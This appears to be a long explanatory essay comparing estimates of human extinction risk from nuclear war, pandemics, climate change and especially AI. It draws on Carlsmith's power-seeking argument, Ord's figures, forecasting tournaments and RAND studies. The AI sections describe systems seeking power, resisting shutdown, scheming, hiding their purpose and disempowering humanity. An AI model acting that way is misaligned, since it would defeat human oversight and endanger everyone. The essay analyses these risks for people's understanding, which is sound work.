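The 10 million deaths in the 2024 survey would be only about 0.1% of humanity. Blast, heat and radiation could kill far more than that in a full-scale war, but most arguments that a war could end humanity rely on nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that no weapon had hit.

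Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. The dispute is mainly over how much soot would rise high enough to cool the planet. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect. Robock and other proponents of nuclear winter replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel and that the simulation stopped too early. Neither side can check its models against a burning modern city, and the fires of the Second World War left few measurements of soot.

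Five billion deaths would still leave about three billion people alive. Extinction would require the survivors to die out everywhere, including in places such as Australia and New Zealand, where models show smaller food losses. Nobody has a good model of that step. The table below follows Hellman's chain to the end, using purely illustrative figures for the last step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed the lowest figure, 0.1%.

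| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major crisis, per year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Crisis leads to use of a nuclear weapon | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| First use leads to full-scale war | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Full-scale war, per year** | 0.02% | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| Full-scale war causes extinction | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Extinction over 74 years, to 2100** | 0.0015% | 0.09% | 3.6% |

The probability of war varies by a factor of 25 across the table, and the last step adds another factor of 100.

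Forecasters seem to disagree in a similar way. In the 2022 tournament, the nuclear experts' median estimate for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters' (8% against 4%), but their median for extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as high (0.55% against 0.074%).

### Pandemics

Pandemics happen often enough to be counted, with at least four influenza pandemics since 1918, as well as COVID-19. In 2016 Infection Control Today's *Report Says Future Pandemics Pose Massive Risks to Human Lives* described a commission's estimate that at least one pandemic would emerge in the next 100 years, with a 20% chance of four or more. If pandemics arrive at random at a steady rate, that 20% corresponds to an average of about 2.3 per century.

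This frequency is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, less than 3% of the world's population. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost every isolated community and kill nearly everyone there, while people did all they could to avoid it. Specialists who take the extinction risk seriously worry mainly about engineered diseases, because someone might design one to cause as much harm as possible, and the long record of human survival includes no such attempts.

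In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed researchers at a conference in Oxford about global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance that a pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100 was 10% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a natural one. For extinction, the medians were 2% and 0.05%, a factor of 40 apart. Dividing the extinction medians by the billion-death medians gives only a rough guide, but it suggests that respondents thought about one in five engineered pandemics on that scale would end humanity, compared with one in 100 natural ones.

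Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used the 2% figure in one of three approaches in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). The other two start from evidence closer to a historical record.

The second approach starts from the risk posed by research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A risk assessment of such work in the United States implied a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident would start one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that three quarters of the research happens in other countries. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end humanity.

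For the third approach, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past attacks and wars, whose death tolls roughly follow a power law. In a power law with an exponent of 0.5, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about a third as common. If there is one biological attack a year, the chance that it kills more than five billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. They assumed that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, and added a smaller risk from biological warfare.

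| Approach | Annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | About 1 in 5,000, if the 2% is spread evenly to 2100 |
| Accidents and misuse in research | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Extrapolation from attacks and wars | About 1 in 500,000 |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because the models cover different routes to disaster, but much of it comes from assumptions that nobody can check. The second approach assumes that 1 in 10,000 research-related pandemics would end humanity. If the share were 1 in 100, its results would be 100 times as high. In the third approach, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack that kills five billion people about nine times less likely, and the data come from attacks that killed a tiny fraction of that number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know whether spending on biosecurity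 was worthwhile, and they concluded that it was, even on their lower estimates, provided that future generations count.

More recent work has focused on how AI might change the first step. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, and fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic genetic material had to be screened.

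Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests showed that one model had done so by the spring of 2025. They badly underestimated the pace of AI, though this does not by itself show that their 1.5% estimate was wrong. Someone who had associated that level of skill with the world of 2030 might still revise the estimate on learning that it had arrived sooner. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about 1 in 80,000 of those alive, and the study offers no way to infer the risk of human extinction from the risk of an epidemic that size.

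### Climate change

Climate change is already under way, and scientists have good models of its effects on temperature, rainfall and sea level. Extinction would also depend on how the resulting hunger, migration, war and government failures affected billions of people, and no model covers all of that. A climate scientist can estimate the chance of 4°C of warming from physics and emissions. Estimating whether such warming has a one in 100 or a one in a million chance of ending humanity would require predicting how societies behave under conditions they have never faced, and most climate scientists decline to give a number.

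Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, thinks this reluctance has left a dangerous gap in research. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), he and ten colleagues argue that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more, given its likely importance. They point out that climatic change played a part in all five of Earth's great mass extinctions and in the collapse of some past societies. They also expect much of the danger to be indirect. For example, warming could provoke a war between nuclear powers or leave humanity too weak to recover from another disaster. In one of their projections, two billion people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today.

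That projection assumes high emissions and rapid population growth. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that such extreme emissions scenarios have become implausible, and that studies of climate impacts already use them too much. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks remain neglected and plausible. They argued that severe warming does not require extreme emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected, and that moderate warming might cause a disaster in a fragile world.

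Better evidence could settle part of this argument. Emissions over the next 20 years will show which scenarios were realistic, and further research should narrow the range for the climate's sensitivity. Neither would establish how likely a much hotter world is to kill everyone. *Climate Endgame* gives no probability for that, but calls for research into how it could happen. Treating climate change as a cause of other disasters also makes risk estimates harder to combine. If warming leads to a nuclear war that ends humanity, someone who adds separate estimates for climate change and nuclear war may count the same extinction twice.

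### Assessments across hazards

Reviews that compare all these hazards rely on the same few estimates. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, surveys the causes that researchers consider plausible and reports expert judgements of their likelihood where these exist. Ó hÉigeartaigh stresses that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. The review makes the estimates easier to compare but adds no new evidence about the final step from catastrophe to extinction.

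In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published a three-year study that modelled how much death and disability each of 17 threats could cause by 2100. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission judged two of them to have "extinction potential": nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious uses of AI, including the creation of biological weapons. The commission placed climate change and natural pandemics in a lower tier of major catastrophes, alongside obesity and smoking. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely this century, and mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules, because it was too early to quantify the danger.

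The Commission's co-chair Natalia Kanem described the extinction risk from the two gravest threats as "non-zero", a description that fits both one in ten and one in a billion. According to Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026), the Commission had no historical record to model, so it relied on expert opinion and on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. In that tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. The Commission's judgement therefore does not independently confirm the tournament's results. The forecasts were also four years old by then and predated the release of ChatGPT.

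The Commission's unit of measurement helps explain why obesity appears on the same list as nuclear war. It counted disability-adjusted life years, which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death, and set a threshold of one billion. If extinction took 40 healthy years from each of eight billion people, the loss would be 320 billion. A 0.4% chance of that is an expected loss of about 1.3 billion, and a 3% chance is 9.6 billion. The Commission estimated that better policy on obesity, diet and exercise could save up to 23.1 billion. On this measure, extinction is a smaller problem than obesity even at the AI specialists' estimate, because the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

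## Why existential risk researchers give high estimates, above all for AI

Nobody has yet built a machine that outperforms people at everything that gives them power over the world, so there is no base rate for the harm such a machine would do. Existential risk researchers still rank AI at or near the top of the risks they study.

Existential risk researchers reason that the past can look equally safe whether a new technology will turn out to be deadly or harmless, so they have to rely on arguments about how the technology would work and what people would do with it. Many of them think the best judges are people who have studied those arguments for years and heard most of the objections, much as a patient with a rare disease would prefer a doctor who had studied it. Others, including the philosopher David Thorstad, trust abstract arguments much less when there is little data to support them.

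*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a detailed version of the argument about AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on existential risk. He starts by observing that humans control their surroundings far more than other species do, largely because they are better at planning, learning and cooperating. Machines could become much better still, since they are free of many of the brain's limits. For instance, a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock runs about ten million times faster.

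A machine that makes plans could achieve almost any goal more easily with more money, computing power or influence, and it would usually fail if someone switched it off. If its goal conflicted with what people wanted, it would have an incentive to gain power over them and resist correction. This is the main reason for treating AI as a special danger, since a hazard like radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't react to people's attempts to contain it.

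Some researchers support this argument by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can decide how to build and test AI.

### From the 2008 survey to *The Precipice*

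The community was giving high estimates long before today's AI systems existed. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100 among people at the Oxford conference. Twelve years later, Toby Ord gave a similar total of one in six, or about 17%, in his book *The Precipice*, although his estimate covers more than extinction.

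| Hazard | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% | No separate figure |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Not asked | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | Not asked | 1 in 1,000 |
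| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | Not asked | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | Not asked | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | Not asked | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **19%** | **1 in 6** |

In a 2008 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as for AI causing human extinction. For nuclear war, the medians were 10% for at least a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. Respondents apparently thought that an AI disaster on that scale would be unlikely to leave survivors, but that a nuclear war probably would.

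Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which could have raised the medians. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. The result for molecular nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines atom by atom, is another reason for caution. The technology tied with AI as the greatest danger in 2008, but Ord did not give it a separate figure.

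Ord's numbers are one person's judgement after studying the evidence on each hazard. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he told readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective, and meant them to show the right order of magnitude. He put the risk from AI at about one in ten because he thought there was about an even chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and, if they did, a one in five chance that humanity would not come through it safely.

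The total depends heavily on Ord's estimate of the risk from AI. If everything else stayed the same, the total would be about 12% if the true risk from AI were a third of his estimate, and about 36% if it were three times his estimate.

Ord reviewed four of the risks in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers, because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed by that much. But he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while for pandemics and AI some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

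Two developments had lowered Ord's estimate for climate change. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that people had reduced the danger by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas the research on warming showed that the danger had been smaller all along. On nuclear war, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a likely new arms race, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

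For AI, the reassuring change was the rise of language models. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing programs that aimed to win and had no information about human values. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and don't have to pursue goals at all. But the world's largest companies had begun racing one another to build them. Language models have since become somewhat less reassuring. Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) summarises a podcast interview in which Ord described language models that seek goals and even scheme because their training rewards success.

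In July 2026 Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, though he stressed how uncertain this was. In 2020 he had given about an even chance of such powerful AI by 2120. If he now thought it almost certain by 2120, and still gave a one in five chance of disaster if it was built, his estimate of the risk from AI would be close to 20%. But he may also have changed his mind about the chance of disaster.

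### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the risk into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

1. **People will be able to build the dangerous kind of AI at a feasible cost (65%).** Such a system would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. It would also make plans, and understand what it could gain from having power over people.
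2. **There will be strong incentives to build it (80%).** Many valuable tasks seem to need planning, though collections of specialised tools might do them instead.
3. **Safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use (40%).** Developers select systems for good behaviour in training without directly controlling or understanding their goals. Carlsmith gives this less than an even chance because testing may reveal most problems, and developers have reasons to avoid systems they don't trust.
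4. **Some of these systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).** Competition would push people to take risks, although earlier and smaller failures might make them more careful.
5. **The power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).** A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so there is a long way to go from there to losing control of the world.
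6. **This will be an existential catastrophe (95%).** The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the AI systems would create a good future anyway.

Multiplying the credences gives the overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He regards the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

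He also doubts his own position. The argument describes one very specific future, and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong. And he talks about AI mostly with people who already worry about it, which he expects to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

### What multiplication does to the answer

Raising Carlsmith's credence in each of the first five premises by ten percentage points would increase the result from 5% to 12%, so he could have reached his later estimate without changing his mind much about any of them.

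People may consistently underestimate the probability of each step. Judging the fifth premise properly requires imagining a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, warnings have failed, the technical problem has proved hard and developers have used dangerous systems anyway. These conditions make further failure more likely, but people judging from the present may not fully account for them. People also hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the overall estimate.

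A list of steps can also leave out routes to disaster. An AI system might seek power without meeting Carlsmith's full definition, or people might build one out of curiosity even if there was little to gain. Carlsmith accepts that his result is a lower limit for the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He does not count disasters in which people use obedient AI to seize power.

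But a short list can make the result too high if it leaves out something that has to happen. If disaster required one more event with a 50% chance, and none of the six credences allowed for it, the estimate would fall by half. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

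Some reviewers objected to the report's overall framing. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that the report is framed around avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state requires four things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of success is 41% and the risk is 59%. Reluctance to give probabilities near 100% then makes the risk look higher, so this framing replaces one possible bias with its opposite.

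Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. MIRI describes human extinction as "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Most of the community is less certain, and AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimates 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

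### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters assess Carlsmith's report. The forecasters first made estimates alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The table also shows the chance that each premise is true together with all those before it.

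| Premise | Carlsmith | All so far | Superforecasters | All so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous AI is feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe AI is much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

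The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous AI and how hard it would be to make it safe. Both sets of estimates imply a 10% to 14% chance that power-seeking AI will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagreed most about whether such a disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 5%.

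They also disagreed about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith sees that as largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority. But this disagreement explains only a small part of the gap. If the superforecasters had answered 95%, as he did, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

When the superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their answers for the individual steps. This is consistent with the concern that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low a result, though multiplying a group's medians can also produce a misleading figure. Their answers imply a higher risk over a longer period. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks) by 2070, and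 a 6% chance that, if it came by then, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, which together imply a risk of at least 2.4%.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. Still, he recognised that he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had agreed with him, so consistency required him to become less confident when they didn't. He also acknowledged that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining their reasoning, in which case their numbers would deserve more trust than their written arguments suggest.

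AI has advanced a great deal since then. As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an AI model has disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* nevertheless judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios reports. Treating Carlsmith's first two premises as certain, with the other credences unchanged, would raise his result from 5% to about 10%, but the superforecasters' product only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Faster progress alone would therefore not make the two estimates converge.

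### Whether AI could kill everyone

Some sceptics doubt that even a very capable and hostile AI could cause extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes a study in which three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

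The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone infected, so it judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

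According to Vermeer, any of these plans would work only if an AI system had extinction as its goal, controlled the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept running without human support. The team considered extinction very hard to achieve, though not impossible.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such risks, responded with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that people cannot list every method available to something much more intelligent than they are, and that an AI system would not need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once in control of the world, an AI system could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, if that was its goal.

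The example shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extermination, but it makes control look too easy. Germany already had an army in the country, and the occupation ended after five years, whereas Carlsmith's fifth premise requires nearly everyone to be disempowered permanently. A sceptic of the appeal to unknown methods can fairly ask for at least one convincing example, while a believer can answer that chess players lose to computers without being able to predict the winning moves.

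RAND's findings are therefore much stronger evidence against high estimates of *extinction*, such as the 5% for AI in the 2008 survey, than against Carlsmith's estimate, because his argument doesn't depend on human deaths.

Humanity might also lose control without a conflict. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon's mathematical model of group decisions. In the model, people can lose control by automating decisions, by giving AI systems a say in them, or by letting AI determine which options they see. Each step might be sensible by itself, but people could eventually lack the skills to take control back, or find it too disruptive to remove AI from the institutions that rely on it.

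The model shows how this could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. Carlsmith's 5% does not include this route to permanent disempowerment, because no AI system has to seek power or cause a trillion dollars of damage for it to happen.

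## Why skilled forecasters give lower estimates

Someone who can't find a mistake in Carlsmith's argument may still doubt its conclusion, because persuasive predictions of disaster have usually been wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because farmers in Asia and Latin America were switching to higher-yielding wheat and rice. Skilled forecasters commonly start with how similar cases turned out before considering how the new one differs.

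This habit also makes many of them doubt predictions of rapid technological change. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worries about AI more than most but could see why others disagreed. He said that for 75 years, human-level AI had seemed about 30 years away to anyone who followed AI through news headlines. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than people predicted.

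People who predict disaster can also overlook the measures people take to protect themselves. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) most often estimated that, historically, a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years. At that rate, the chance of another such pandemic by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. For non-engineered diseases, the median superforecaster gave 3.63% and the median biosecurity expert gave 8.14%. Most forecasters went below the historical rate because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. Some added that many of the worst epidemics struck populations with no previous exposure to a disease, as smallpox did in the Americas.

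Superforecasters also have a track record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. Most specialists have no such record, and a specialist in nuclear strategy or AI may never have had a forecast scored. If the two groups disagree and neither can prove its case, it seems reasonable to give more weight to the people who have often been right before.

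Past predictions of human extinction will always look wrong, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test. Being right about elections also doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Checking that would take thousands of forecasts of rare events.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar reverses these figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the main questions, so the larger number must be theirs. The superforecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study or done very well in later contests that Good Judgment ran.

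The organisers found experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments and organisations that work on existential risk. These experts may not represent their fields. Eight of the 14 biosecurity experts were graduate students. McCluskey, who dealt with only some of the participants, noticed none with substantial machine learning expertise.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote out their reasons. They later joined teams and discussed one another's forecasts. Each team wrote a summary giving the best argument for its median, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and the points still in dispute. The published medians come from the final stage, after participants had a chance to revise their forecasts.

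Rewarding extinction forecasts for accuracy was impractical, because nobody would be alive to collect a prize if extinction happened, and the organisers would otherwise have had to wait until 2100 to give one. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants made their own forecasts, also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and were scored on how close those predictions came. The organisers also rewarded persuasive reasoning and accurate forecasts of nearer events.

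In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who understand others' views also judge the future better, this pattern supports the low estimates. However, the top fifth included only five AI experts. Superforecasters also outscored experts only when predicting the views of other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts.

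Karger and colleagues found that participants with the strongest belief in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. People who find an argument convincing are likely to expect that others will too. Reciprocal scoring may therefore penalise people for holding an unusual view, even if it is correct.

The table shows the medians for 2100. Extinction again means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

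| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| **Any cause** | **9%** | **20%** | **1%** | **6%** |

The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey held after the tournament, because the funders worried that detailed discussion could spread dangerous information. Only seven biosecurity experts answered it. The organisers did not ask about climate change, since its effects would probably be too slow to kill 10% of humanity within five years.

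The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 from natural hazards other than disease at 0.0043%. Humanity's survival so far suggests a probable upper limit of 0.09%, about 20 times their estimate.

Participants also estimated when humanity would die out. The superforecasters' median was the year 15,000 and the experts' was 6261, according to Williams. If the risk stayed at the level each group expected for this century, humanity would have an even chance of going extinct by about the year 7400 on the superforecasters' estimate, and by about 2900 on the experts'. Both groups therefore seem to think the risk will fall if humanity survives the next few generations.

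### Small disasters and large ones

The two groups largely agreed where there were good data. Alexander points out that they gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed much more about events that had never happened.

Superforecasters and experts also disagreed more about larger disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and the median nuclear expert gave 4.5%, though only four nuclear experts answered. The gap was wider for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and wider still for extinction.

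The experts' estimates rise relative to the superforecasters' as outcomes become more severe, and this pattern is even clearer for biological risks. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.68 laboratory escapes that kill over 1,000 people by 2050, slightly more than the experts' 0.5. But the experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100, about two and a half times the superforecasters' 4%. Their estimate of the chance that such a pathogen causes extinction was 100 times the superforecasters' estimate.

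Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians suggests that superforecasters expected about 1 in 80 catastrophes from engineered pathogens to kill everyone, and experts about 1 in 3. For nuclear weapons, the figures are about 1 in 54 and 1 in 15. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of routes the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

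Base rates did little to settle how likely a nuclear catastrophe is. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most forecasters put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years.

Some forecasters used the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule gives 3/*n* as an approximate upper limit on its annual probability, with 95% confidence. For 77 years the limit is 3.9%, which would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely. The superforecasters' estimate of 4% by 2100 is equivalent to only about 0.05% a year. Because 77 years without a catastrophe is consistent with an annual risk more than 70 times as high, their low estimate must come mostly from judgement.

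Much of that judgement concerned nuclear winter. Many forecasters thought that killing 10% of humanity would take either a very large attack on cities or a severe nuclear winter, and some distrusted the research on nuclear winter. They noticed that many of the scientists who study it had campaigned for arms control. One team admitted it couldn't tell whether the campaigning had influenced the science or the other way round.

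The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. A general view of how fragile civilisation is, whether it comes from evidence or temperament, could affect someone's estimates for both AI and nuclear weapons, whereas specialist knowledge of AI would not by itself lead them to expect more deaths from nuclear weapons.

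### Why the forecasters gave low estimates for AI

Hadshar collects the reasons teams gave for their AI forecasts. Sceptics doubted that enlarging existing models would be enough to match human abilities, and pointed out that confident predictions of human-level AI had failed before.

Superforecasters' expectations also implied slow progress. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model to estimate when developers would have enough computing power to train AI that transforms the economy. Cotra's median date was 2050 in the 2020 version and 2040 by 2022. With the superforecasters' estimates as inputs, the model gives about 2090, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

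Later events have undermined this part of the sceptics' case. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that then happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Slow timelines explain only some of the gap, though. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without the assumption.

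Many forecasters also doubted that AI could kill nearly everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps 10,000 people belong to groups with no outside contact. Another team argued that an AI system fighting for control would have no more reason to hunt down remote communities than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

Sceptics also expected people to fight back. They argued that an AI system would need to control mines, chip supplies and robot factories before it could do without people, and that the world's armed forces would have time to attack those facilities. Others expected governments to regulate AI before it became dangerous, and thought nobody would give it sole control of nuclear weapons.

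The same teams recorded replies to these arguments. An AI system might invent weapons that nobody has thought of. It might also kill people as a side effect, for instance by cooling the planet to suit its computers. Armed forces that want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack might hand decisions to AI despite the danger. A single careless developer could also cause a disaster.

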